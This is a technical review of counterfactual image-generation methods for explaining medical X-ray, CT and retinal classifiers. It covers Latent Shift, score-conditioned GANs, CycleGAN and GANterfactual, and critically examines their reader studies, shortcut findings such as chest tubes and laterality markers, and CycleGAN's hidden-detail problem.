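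For cardiomegaly, the averaged direction had an IoU of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Latent Shift in the same experiment. So a map that contains no information about the classifier can match the expert's box around the heart better than Latent Shift does. Latent Shift scored higher on the smaller findings, with 0.14 against 0.05 for effusion and 0.10 against 0.04 for atelectasis. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly and that small findings appear in different places in different patients, while the heart is always in roughly the same place. A single direction would not handle the varying locations well, whereas Latent Shift computes a new gradient for each X-ray.

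### Did the explanations help radiologists?

Cohen and colleagues used their reader study to test whether Latent Shift helps people detect false positives, cases where the classifier predicts a disease that the patient does not have. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 X-rays on which XRV-all had predicted one of the six findings in the table, 40 for each finding. Half of the predictions were wrong according to the dataset's labels.

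The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with the three gradient heatmaps and once with the Latent Shift video and map. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the classifier was using the correct feature.

| Predictions | Change in confidence with Latent Shift | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (true positives) | +0.15 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
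| Wrong (false positives) | +0.04 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

The gain for correct predictions is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. An explanation that helps with false positives should make readers less confident in wrong predictions, and there was no sign of that here. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that false positives remained difficult to detect and worry that the predictions make readers overconfident, though some of the labels may also have been wrong.

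Latent Shift could still help if it raises confidence more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but the results don't establish that it does. The gain was 0.11 larger for correct predictions. Each group contains 240 ratings, so if the ratings are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.09, and the true gains could be equal.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a later summary of the experiment, breaks down the results by finding. Mass looked best, with confidence rising by 0.25 for correct predictions and falling by 0.15 for wrong ones. For atelectasis, confidence rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These are the two most favourable of six findings, with only 40 ratings in each group, so they are better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as an established result.

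The summary offers a plausible reason for the improvement on masses. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. In the Latent Shift video the port shrank, so the radiologist could see that the classifier was responding to the port and not to a tumour. A counterfactual should expose this kind of error, and a video probably makes it much easier to notice than a bright patch on a heatmap would.

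Radiologists' confidence is a weak measure of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier used. A smooth video of a shrinking heart could reassure a radiologist even if the classifier had relied on something else. The study compared a video with still images, so the format alone might explain the gain in confidence. A better control would be a video made from a different classifier, or from a latent direction that barely affects the prediction. If radiologists found those videos just as convincing, their confidence would be poor evidence about the explanation's content. The two displays also looked different, so the radiologists always knew which method they were rating. One radiologist's initials, E.Z., match those of a co-author, Evan Zucker.

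The radiologists answered the question about the correct feature by judging pictures the autoencoder generated. Their answers are evidence about the classifier only if those pictures are faithful, which the study did not test with readers. Cohen and colleagues conclude from the answers that their classifiers generally use the right features, and they report that the ratings tended to be higher where the IoU was higher.

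### The chest tubes

Pneumothorax was the exception to the favourable ratings. Both radiologists singled it out in their written comments, and one was sure the classifier "sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube". Doctors insert a chest tube to drain the trapped air, so a tube in the X-ray usually means someone has already made the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube would do well on a test set full of treated patients but could miss the untreated ones, who most need the diagnosis.

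Cohen and colleagues consider this consistent with the very low IoU. They add that the classifier's input images, at 224 by 224 pixels, are probably too coarse to show the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung. Both could be true, since a classifier is more likely to rely on a tube when its images don't show the lung's edge.

Evidence from other classifiers supports the suspicion. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) recounts that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a DenseNet-121 trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one of the collections used to train XRV-all. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without them. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports a starker pattern for small pneumothoraces. The experimenters trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of each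 of several large medical models. Most of these classifiers did well when the patient had a chest drain, but none did better than guessing when the patient didn't.

These tests split the images by whether a tube is present and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two groups, which requires no generator. Nobody in the reader study did this for XRV-all, so its reliance on chest tubes remains a well-founded suspicion. It is also unclear how much Latent Shift contributed to that suspicion, because the radiologist who raised it wrote that the classifier struggled with pneumothorax under both kinds of explanation, and any radiologist would know that chest tubes are used to treat pneumothorax.

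### Later comparisons

Two tests from 2023 compared Latent Shift with other ways of explaining chest X-ray classifiers. In *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) checked whether explanations were specific to a disease. They took four X-rays, only one of which showed a given disease, and made a map for that disease on each. They then measured the share of the total highlighting that fell on the X-ray that showed the disease. A method that highlighted all four equally would score 0.25.

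| Method | CheXpert | NIH | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Shift | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Attri-Net | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

SHAP hides patches of the image in different combinations to estimate how much each one contributes. Attri-Net, the researchers' own classifier, generates counterfactual maps and bases its predictions on them. Of the five methods they applied to an ordinary classifier, Latent Shift was the best on two of the three datasets. On CheXpert, however, it was barely better than highlighting everything equally, so it needs to be checked on each new dataset.

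The other test used planted shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to between 20% and 100% of the cardiomegaly images in CheXpert and trained classifiers on the result. They then selected images on which adding the shortcut flipped the prediction, so a correct explanation should highlight the shortcut. For each explanation method, they measured how much of the shortcut was among the 10% of pixels highlighted most strongly. SHAP and Attri-Net scored highest, and the researchers recommend SHAP for ordinary classifiers.

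This is a fairer test than overlap with a disease, because the experimenters knew that the classifier was using the shortcut. But it did not test the video, which is Latent Shift's main appeal. A person might notice a hospital tag fading in the video even if it barely shows on the map, provided the autoencoder can reproduce the tag.

### From X-rays to CT scans

In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) extended Latent Shift to CT scans, which consist of many slices through the body. An autoencoder for whole scans needs a lot of data and memory, so they trained a VQGAN on about 1.4 million separate slices. To explain a prediction, the program encodes and decodes every slice, stacks the results into a whole scan and gives it to the classifier. It then computes the gradient for only about ten slices at a time and leaves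 the others unedited.

The first test of Latent Shift used a model with a known target, a lung segmentation model that labels each pixel as lung or not lung. Adding up the model's outputs gives a measure of lung size. When Latent Shift lowered this total, the lungs in the image shrank, which confirms that the method can show a large, simple feature when the model depends on it. At larger shifts the total stopped falling, probably because the VQGAN could not generate lungs that small.

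The pleural effusion test used 77 scans with the condition and 322 without it. The average prediction was 0.24 for the scans with effusion and 0.05 for the others. Editing the scans with effusion lowered their average to 0.15, about halfway to the average for the others. The figure reported for each scan is the lowest prediction from editing any one group of up to 12 slices, so part of an effusion that extends beyond those slices would remain in the classifier's input.

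In the scan they show, the fluid around the lung visibly shrank, which they take as evidence that the classifier uses the right feature. This interpretation is reasonable, but they had not tested the pictures with clinicians. They also acknowledge that the VQGAN may be unable to change some features the classifier uses, and may also change unrelated ones.

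## How does a GAN learn to raise or lower a classifier's score step by step?

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN whose generator takes the desired classifier score as an input, whereas Latent Shift follows the classifier's gradient without targeting a particular score. A user can give the GAN a chest X-ray, request versions that the classifier will score at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on, and see what changes as the score rises. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to preserve more detail in X-rays.

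The generator usually produces an image that the classifier gives the requested score. But it also learns what real images with that score look like, so if the heart in the generated images grows as the score rises, that may reflect the training images as much as the classifier.

### Three losses

Write f(x) for the classifier's score on the image x, between 0 and 1, and c for the score the user asks for. An encoder E turns the image into a latent code, and the generator G draws the counterfactual image from the code and the request:

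$$x_c = G(E(x),c)$$

GANs handle categories more easily than continuous numbers, so Singla and colleagues divide the classifier's score range, from 0 to 1, into equal bins. With ten bins, a target score of 0.75 falls in the eighth bin, and the GAN is given that bin as its target. They sort the training images into bins by the classifier's scores, so the GAN needs no diagnoses from doctors. In the X-ray study, each bin held 2,500 to 3,000 images. More bins make the sequence smoother, but each training batch has to cover all of them, so GPU memory limits the number of bins.

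The first loss rewards realism for the requested bin. The discriminator receives an image and a bin number n, and computes

$$r(x)+\sum_{i<n} v_i^\top \phi(x)$$

Here r(x) measures how real the image looks, φ(x) is a list of features the discriminator has extracted, and each vector v is a learned set of weights for one boundary between bins. Requesting the eighth bin adds seven of these terms and requesting the ninth adds eight, so neighbouring bins share most of their terms. To get a high score from the discriminator, the generator has to produce something that looks like a real image from the requested bin.

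The second loss compares the requested score with the one the frozen classifier actually gives, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(f(x_c)\,\Vert\,c\big)$$

If the requested score is 0.9, this loss is about 0.31 when the classifier gives 0.6 and about 0.01 when it gives 0.85. StylEx's classifier loss is similar but only compares a photograph with its reconstruction. Here the loss applies to edited images, so the generator learns to make counterfactuals during training and needs no search afterwards.

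The third loss covers two kinds of reconstruction. When the requested score equals the original score, the generator should return the original image. When it has changed the image to reach another score, feeding the result back in with the original score should undo the change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\lVert x-G(E(x),f(x))\rVert_1+\lVert x-G(E(x_c),f(x))\rVert_1$$

Without this loss, the generator could answer every request for a high score with the same convincing picture of somebody else.

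### Smiles, ages and a planted bias

The 2019 experiments used celebrity faces and chest X-rays at 128 by 128 pixels. The main comparison was with xGEM, which searches the latent space of a VAE separately for each image. Singla and colleagues' images were much more realistic, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 36 for smiling and 53 for age, compared with 106 and 118 for xGEM. According to a face-recognition network, 85% of the faces edited for smiling and 72% of those edited for age still showed the same person, compared with none of xGEM's faces, which were blurry.

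Singla and colleagues checked how often an edited image's code was closer to the code of its original than to that of any other edited image. This was true for 88% of the smiling edits but only 28% of the X-rays. In the X-rays, the generator kept the size and shape of the lungs but reproduced details such as the collarbones less well.

Training the GAN to match the requested score also makes the images somewhat less realistic. In the age experiment, the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 45 without the score-matching loss to 53 with the loss at its normal weight and 71 at 100 times that weight.

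To test whether the method could reveal a bias, the researchers trained one smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was male, and another on a balanced set. They then used a separate gender classifier to count how often the edit changed the person's gender.

| Requested change | Biased classifier | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Towards smiling | 12% | 7% |
| Towards not smiling | 35% | 8% |

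The bias is clear when the edit removes a smile but faint when it adds one. The published description doesn't make clear whether both GANs trained on the same photographs. If the GAN for the biased classifier trained on the skewed photographs, it could have learned to link smiling with gender directly from them.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk mostly missed the bias when they looked at the edited faces and said whether just the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. For the biased classifier, the majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the images, but most of the images showed no change in gender. Singla and colleagues report 93.75% accuracy on this task, but they count "smile" as the correct answer even for the biased classifier. They note that the difference is much easier to see beside the balanced classifier's results, which a real user wouldn't have.

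A single sequence of images can also combine several cues or leave one out. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that responds to jagged borders, the size of the mole and a surgeon's pen marks. One sequence might show the mole growing but never reveal the pen marks. *DISSECT* adds a second input to Singla and colleagues' GAN to select one of several routes to the requested score. Another network predicts which route the generator took from the images before and after the edit, and training penalises the generator when the routes are hard to tell apart.

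This should make a hidden shortcut more likely to appear. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also argue that the model "supports fidelity by design", because training minimises the difference between the requested and obtained scores. But that shows only that each route reaches its requested score, not which of the visible changes along the route caused the score to change.

### Why pacemakers disappear

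The X-ray study used 256 by 256 pixel images and a DenseNet-121 classifier trained on the MIMIC-CXR collection. An ordinary GAN with an encoder tends to lose small or unusual objects in such images, including pacemakers, wires and screws. Like the small deposit in the retinal example, a missing pacemaker adds little to the average pixel error. The discriminator is also unlikely to penalize the omission, since most real chest X-rays don't contain a pacemaker.

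For an explanation this is a serious fault. If the pacemaker vanishes as the score for cardiomegaly falls, a doctor may conclude that the classifier was relying on it. Singla and colleagues therefore replaced the plain pixel difference with a context-aware reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}(x,x')=\sum_j \frac{S_j(x)\odot\lVert x-x'\rVert_1}{\sum S_j(x)}+D_{KL}\big(O(x)\,\Vert\,O(x')\big)$$

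The network S divides the X-ray into heart, lungs and background, and the first term averages the error within each region. If the heart fills a tenth of the picture, an error spread across it counts ten times as much as it would in an average over the whole image. The second term uses an object detector, O, which finds likely foreign objects in the original. The loss grows if the detector's confidence scores for those objects are lower in the reconstruction.

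The researchers then took X-rays in which the detector had found an object and counted how often it found the object again in the counterfactual.

| Object | Plain pixel loss | Context-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 40% | 52% |
| Other hardware | 32% | 63% |

This is an improvement, but almost half the pacemakers still disappear. The detector that measures success also supplied the training loss, so these figures may overstate how many pacemakers are kept. Singla and colleagues suggest that the detector's 80% accuracy may partly explain the low scores. Another likely reason is that the loss applies only to the two reconstructions, so it doesn't directly require the counterfactual to keep the pacemaker.

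The extra loss also builds in an assumption about what should stay the same. If a classifier did rely on pacemakers, a generator that had learned to preserve them would be less likely to show it. To test for this reliance separately, Singla and colleagues took 300 X-rays with a pacemaker and a positive prediction of cardiomegaly, masked the pacemaker and filled the gap from its surroundings. The prediction changed by only 0.03 on average. An average can hide larger effects in some patients, but this is good evidence that the classifier relies little on pacemakers, because the test edits real X-rays and needs no generator. So when a pacemaker vanishes from one of these counterfactuals, the generator is probably the cause.

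### How often the score changes

The study compared the method with xGEM and with CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of images. The CycleGAN trained on X-rays that the classifier had scored above 0.9 or below 0.1, but its loss did not include the classifier. The study counted a counterfactual as successful only if the classifier's score moved by more than 0.8. This is stricter than an ordinary flip rate, which counts any change in the predicted class.

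| Finding | Singla and colleagues | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 98% | 66% | 57% |

CycleGAN had the best (lowest) Fréchet Inception Distance. Singla and colleagues' distances were between 1.3 and 4.3 times as large, and xGEM's were between 3.5 and 12.5 times as large. But the study compared the original X-rays with edited versions of the same X-rays, so a method that barely changed the image would score very well. Doctors later complained that some CycleGAN images were almost identical to the originals.

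When the researchers removed the loss for matching the score, their success rate fell to between 43% and 45%, close to CycleGAN's. The generator still learned from the discriminator what X-rays in each bin look like, but that was enough for fewer than half the images. The rest of the success came from training against the classifier, so the doubt about faint patterns in StylEx applies here too.

### Heart width and the corner of the lung

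Singla and colleagues then tested whether the edits matched the medical definitions of two findings. For cardiomegaly, they used the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. For pleural effusion, they looked at the costophrenic recess, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. Fluid blunts this corner. A detector scored how healthy each recess looked.

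The table shows the averages for X-rays that the classifier scored below 0.2 (negative) or above 0.8 (positive), before and after the edit.

| Measure | Real negative | Same X-rays, edited to positive | Real positive | Same X-rays, edited to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiothoracic ratio | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Healthy recess score | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All four changes are statistically significant and in the medically expected direction. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information.

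These measurements don't prove that the classifier uses heart size, just as the exudates in StylEx's retinal images didn't prove that the classifier there used exudates. If this classifier responded only to fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart, the real X-rays in the top bin would still show larger hearts, and training against the discriminator would teach the generator to draw them.

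The measurements do show that the generator draws recognisable changes associated with each disease. The generator trained without the score-matching loss would have been a useful control, because if the hearts in its images grew just as much, the growth probably came from the training images. The study reports that generator's realism and success rate but not its cardiothoracic ratios.

The sizes of the changes suggest that the classifier responds to more than these two measures. Moving an X-ray from a clear negative to a clear positive widened the heart relative to the chest by only 0.03 on average, while the real groups differ by 0.10. The changes also varied so much (standard deviation 0.07) that in perhaps a third of the X-rays the heart didn't get relatively wider. For effusion, the two edited groups had recess scores of 0.56 and 0.61, a small difference for images at opposite ends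 of the classifier's scale. The detector may work less well on generated images, but something other than the recess may also be moving the score.

In another test, Singla and colleagues subtracted one extreme counterfactual from the other to map the pixels that changed most, then erased those pixels from the original X-ray, filling each gap from its surroundings. The classifier's score fell faster than when they erased the pixels highlighted by gradient-based heatmaps. So the edits seem to change regions that matter to the classifier, although the test can't show whether the heart's width or its brightness matters there. They also warn that the X-rays become unrealistic as more pixels are erased, which makes the classifier's response less reliable.

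### What twelve radiology residents thought

Twelve doctors training in radiology each looked at six X-rays and the classifier's predictions for cardiomegaly. They saw each prediction first without an explanation and then with three explanations, one at a time in random order: a heatmap, a loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video of the gradual counterfactuals. They rated how much they agreed with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

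| Statement | No explanation | Heatmap | CycleGAN | Gradual counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system made its assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

The residents also chose the gradual counterfactuals as the most helpful explanation in 57% of cases. The counterfactuals were significantly better on understanding than no explanation, but not significantly better than the heatmap. The analysis treated the 72 answers to each question as independent even though they came from 12 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

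The written comments show that residents could feel they understood the classifier without any explanation. In 23 responses to the prediction alone, they either based their understanding on the prediction being right or assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. One resident wrote, "I assume the AI is just measuring the width of the heart".

In 17 responses, residents complained that the counterfactuals changed the density or brightness of the image, which has nothing to do with cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned a shortcut. But the residents made the same complaint in 17 responses about CycleGAN, which was trained without the classifier's loss. Brightness may therefore differ between the high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays in the data, and both GANs could have learned that difference. An easy way to test whether brightness affects the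 classifier's score would be to change the brightness of real X-rays and score them again.

### One generator per classifier, or one for all

Singla and colleagues trained three separate GANs to explain three outputs of one classifier. Once trained, each GAN makes a counterfactual in one pass, but a new classifier or finding requires another round of training. Kelly and colleagues object that generators need a lot of data and are sensitive to training choices, and retraining for every classifier makes these problems worse.

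xGEM has the opposite costs. It trains one VAE on the images and can use it with any classifier, but it has to run a search for every picture. Its poor realism isn't a fair argument against sharing a generator, because VAEs tend to produce blurry images anyway. A GAN trained once and shared between classifiers would be a better comparison.

A shared generator can also produce a gradual sequence. TraCE, the method in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, builds a 100-dimensional latent space from chest X-rays, then trains a classifier together with a network that estimates the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions. To move from normal to abnormal in steps, it gradually relaxes the requirement to stay close to the original image while keeping the weight on reaching the new prediction constant.

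In an example from *xGEMs* (2018), the search turns a handwritten 5 into a 7. Partway through, the digit looks like a 7 to a person, but the classifier labels it an 8. The VAE generating the images was trained only to reproduce digits, so it couldn't have learned this error from the classifier.

Sharing a generator is especially useful for comparing classifiers. When Cohen and colleagues used one autoencoder to explain several X-ray classifiers, any difference between the pictures had to come from the classifiers. If each classifier has its own GAN, two training runs can produce different pictures even when the classifiers use the same features. To interpret the gender changes in the smile experiment, one would want to train several GANs for each classifier and see how much the results vary, but Singla and colleagues report only one figure for each classifier.

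## Does an image-to-image translation GAN explain the classifier or the data?

Singla and colleagues used CycleGAN only as a baseline, but other researchers have used it as the explanation method. CycleGAN learns to make pictures from one group look like those from another, such as turning X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of lungs with pneumonia. If the groups come from doctors' diagnoses and the classifier plays no part in the training, the generated pictures can only show how the two groups differ. A given classifier may use only some of those differences.

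Pictures made without the classifier's help can still flip its decision. In one recent experiment, they did so about as often as pictures made with its help. A flip is therefore weak evidence that a picture explains the classifier.

### Two generators and a round trip

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for tasks where nobody has matching pairs of pictures. To turn horses into zebras, it needs only a collection X of horse photographs and a separate collection Y of zebra photographs. One generator, G, turns horses into zebras, and a second, F, turns zebras into horses. Each generator has its own discriminator, which compares the results with real photographs of the target animal. The full loss is

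$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F,D_X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cyc}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

The first two terms are ordinary adversarial losses. The cycle loss is small when F can turn the zebra back into the original horse. Like its counterpart in Singla and colleagues' loss, the cycle loss stops the generator from substituting an unrelated picture. Zhu and colleagues set its weight λ to 10.

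CycleGAN has no short latent code to edit. Zhu and colleagues point out that each round trip works like an autoencoder, with the translated picture as the code. The translated picture therefore has to contain everything F needs to redraw the original, including details that don't belong in a picture of the other group.

### Details hidden in the translated picture

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN hides details of the original image in its translation. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. They trained CycleGAN to translate between about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, yet the second generator, which turns maps back into photographs, put the dots back in exactly the right places. The visible map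 could not have shown where the dots were, because a single map fits a huge number of aerial photographs with different roof colours or tree positions.

When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they saw a fine pattern in parts of the map that had looked blank. Adding imperceptible random noise, about three brightness levels out of 256, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the picture had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern, not in the visible roads and buildings.

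The code was also fairly systematic. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a field at one spot, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Each change to the map extended far beyond the tree. Adding both changes to the original map made both trees appear in the reconstructed photograph.

The cycle loss encourages this behaviour by rewarding the first generator for storing information and the second for reading it. Chu and colleagues compare the process to an attack with adversarial examples, in which the first generator learns tiny changes that have a large effect on the second. The second generator becomes easier to attack as training goes on.

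The same problem can arise in medical image translation. A generator that turns an image of a diseased retina into a healthy one should erase the exudates, but the cycle loss requires the other generator to restore them in their original positions. The healthy-looking image may therefore contain a faint record of those positions. If the loss also includes the classifier's output, as in StylEx, such faint patterns may also change the classifier's score.

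### Translators that never see the classifier

Because of this risk, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, trained their CycleGAN without using the classifier. They studied diabetic macular oedema, the same swelling of the retina as in the StylEx experiments. Doctors often screen for it by looking for exudates in ordinary retinal photographs, but a reliable diagnosis requires a three-dimensional scan. A classifier trained on doctors' readings of the photographs had an AUC of 0.74. The same network, trained on the same photographs but with diagnoses from the scans, reached 0.85, evidently by using information in the photographs that doctors were missing.

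Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on photographs of eyes with and without the disease, as diagnosed from the scans. They modified the network so that it could easily copy pixels from input to output and leave irrelevant parts unchanged. They translated 200 photographs to the opposite class, then fed the results back into the same generator up to three more times to exaggerate the changes. A separately trained classifier scored the images at each stage.

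| Times translated | Classifier's AUC, using the original diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.106 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that, after translation, the classifier tends to give higher disease scores to the eyes that were originally healthy. If the translation had only exchanged the two classes, the AUC would have fallen to 0.196 (1 minus 0.804). Two passes were enough to reach that value. After four, the classifier could tell the two groups apart more easily than it could with real photographs, so these images exaggerate the differences between healthy and diseased eyes.

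Two features changed consistently. Exudates appeared or disappeared, and the area around the fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina where vision is sharpest, became lighter or darker. The brightness change was so slight that people could see it only after several passes.

The researchers then looked for the same difference in real photographs. They measured the average red, green and blue in ten concentric discs around the fovea and trained simple classifiers on these 30 numbers. The better classifier, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.76. The presence of exudates alone gave 0.74, and combining it with the color measurements gave 0.82, close to the 0.85 of the full image classifier.

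The colours came from real photographs, so the CycleGAN can't have invented the difference around the fovea or produced it as a side effect of a hidden pattern. The result is weaker evidence about the image classifier, because two models can have similar AUCs while using different cues. The simple classifier would have done just as well even if the image classifier had ignored the colour of the fovea. A more direct test would be to lighten that area in real photographs and score them again with the image classifier.

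Narayanaswamy and colleagues also suggest a physical cause. The retina normally dips at the fovea, and swelling there could change how the surface reflects light. They say this still needs to be validated with paired photographs and scans.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, came closer to a direct test. They trained classifiers as many researchers did early in the pandemic, with COVID-19 X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which suggested that they had learned shortcuts.

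DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate between the two groups of X-rays to see what distinguished them. They accurately call this step "data interpretability", since it did not involve the classifiers. The translated X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But the CycleGAN also changed the brightness of the image borders, added or removed written annotations, and altered the laterality markers, the letters that identify the patient's left or right side.

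The classifiers reliably assigned the translated X-rays to the new class. This shows that the CycleGAN altered enough of the features the classifiers used to change their decisions, which is slightly weaker than DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion that it altered most of them. The lungs and the markers changed in the same images, so either could have changed the decisions.

The next experiment separated them by editing real X-rays without a generator. In one example, the researchers swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four produced a larger rise and none a larger fall.

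They did a similar test with the shoulders, which tend to be higher in the positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, again far more than most random patches did.

The evidence that these classifiers use shortcuts comes from the manual edits. The CycleGAN helped show what the shortcuts might be, although heatmaps had also highlighted the markers, and the idea of moving the shoulders came from them.

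### Adding the classifier to the loss

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) argues that a plain CycleGAN would give valid counterfactuals only for a perfect classifier. Even then, the images might be misleading, because a perfect classifier can ignore some features that separate the classes if others give it the same information.

Their solution is to add the classifier's output to CycleGAN's loss. Write x for a healthy X-ray and y for one with pneumonia, and let C return two probabilities, first for "healthy" and then for "pneumonia". The new term is

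$$\mathcal{L}_{counter}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big\lVert C(G(x))-(0,1)\big\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big\lVert C(F(y))-(1,0)\big\rVert_2^2$$

If G tries to add pneumonia to a healthy X-ray and the classifier gives the result a 30% probability of pneumonia, the loss is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. At 95% it falls to 0.005. The classifier stays fixed. An identity loss also penalises G for changing X-rays that already show pneumonia, and F for changing healthy ones. The cycle loss has a weight of 10, and the other two have a weight of 1.

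The targets of (0, 1) and (1, 0) push the classifier towards complete certainty, so the edits tend to be strong. Mertes and colleagues chose these targets to make the changes obvious to people without medical training. They suggest that targets near the decision boundary, such as (0.49, 0.51), might suit experts better, but they had not tested this thoroughly.

GANterfactual still learns a good deal from the labels, because its discriminators compare the generated images with X-rays grouped by diagnosis. In the score-conditioned GANs of Singla and colleagues, the classifier's scores determine the groups as well as the loss.

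The researchers used 14,863 chest X-rays from a public pneumonia dataset, in which the diseased class was lungs with visible opacity (cloudy areas). They trained a classifier based on AlexNet, a fairly old and simple network, and it was 91.7% accurate on the test images. They deliberately did not try to improve it, because an explanation method should also work when the classifier makes mistakes. They then compared the flip rates of GANterfactual and a plain CycleGAN.

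| Original label | Plain CycleGAN | GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.6% | 99.8% |
| Lung opacity | 42.4% | 87.2% |
| All images | 37.8% | 94.7% |

The plain CycleGAN did much worse here than in the COVID-19 study. One likely reason is that DeGrave and colleagues' two groups came from different sources and differed in many obvious ways that a translator could learn. The pneumonia images came from a single dataset, so there were probably fewer such differences.

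The classifier loss added 57 percentage points to the flip rate, but the flip rates don't show how. The generator may have learned to change the opacity more strongly, or to change some other cue that the classifier uses. It may also have added a faint pattern like the one Chu and colleagues found. The published examples show clear changes in opacity, but a CycleGAN trained on these labels would tend to change opacity even without the classifier loss. A simple first check would be to compress the counterfactual images as JPEGs and score them again. If many of the flips disappeared, a hidden pattern would be the likely cause.

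### What did the users learn?

Mertes and colleagues also tested whether the pictures helped people understand the classifier. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw explanations from one of three methods: GANterfactual, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the most important patches. LRP traces the output back through the network to give each pixel a relevance score.

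The participants looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misclassified. They could move a slider to fade from the original to the explanation, and then predicted whether the classifier had classified the X-ray as pneumonia. Afterwards, they described what they thought the classifier based its predictions on and filled in questionnaires.

The table gives the advantage of GANterfactual over each heatmap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation.

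| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

These effects are large for a study of this kind. They are good evidence that lay people find counterfactual images easier to use than heatmaps, but weaker evidence that people understood this particular classifier.

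The direction of the change gave participants a strong hint in the prediction task, because a counterfactual image is supposed to get the opposite answer from the original. If the lungs grow cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have classified the original as healthy, and if they clear up, as pneumonia. A plain CycleGAN run in the same direction would have given the same hint. The heatmaps helped much less, partly because the researchers had removed the negative values, which had confused people in a pilot study. Mertes and colleagues themselves attribute their images' advantage to showing opacity increasing or decreasing.

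Another weakness is that the scoring of the descriptions assumed the classifier relied on opacity, which nobody had established. Participants got full marks for mentioning opacity or clarity because opacity defined the diseased class in the training data. People who saw heatmaps often wrote that the classifier focused on the spine, the heart or the abdomen. The annotators gave these answers no points, though some of them were right if the classifier did use a shortcut outside the lungs.

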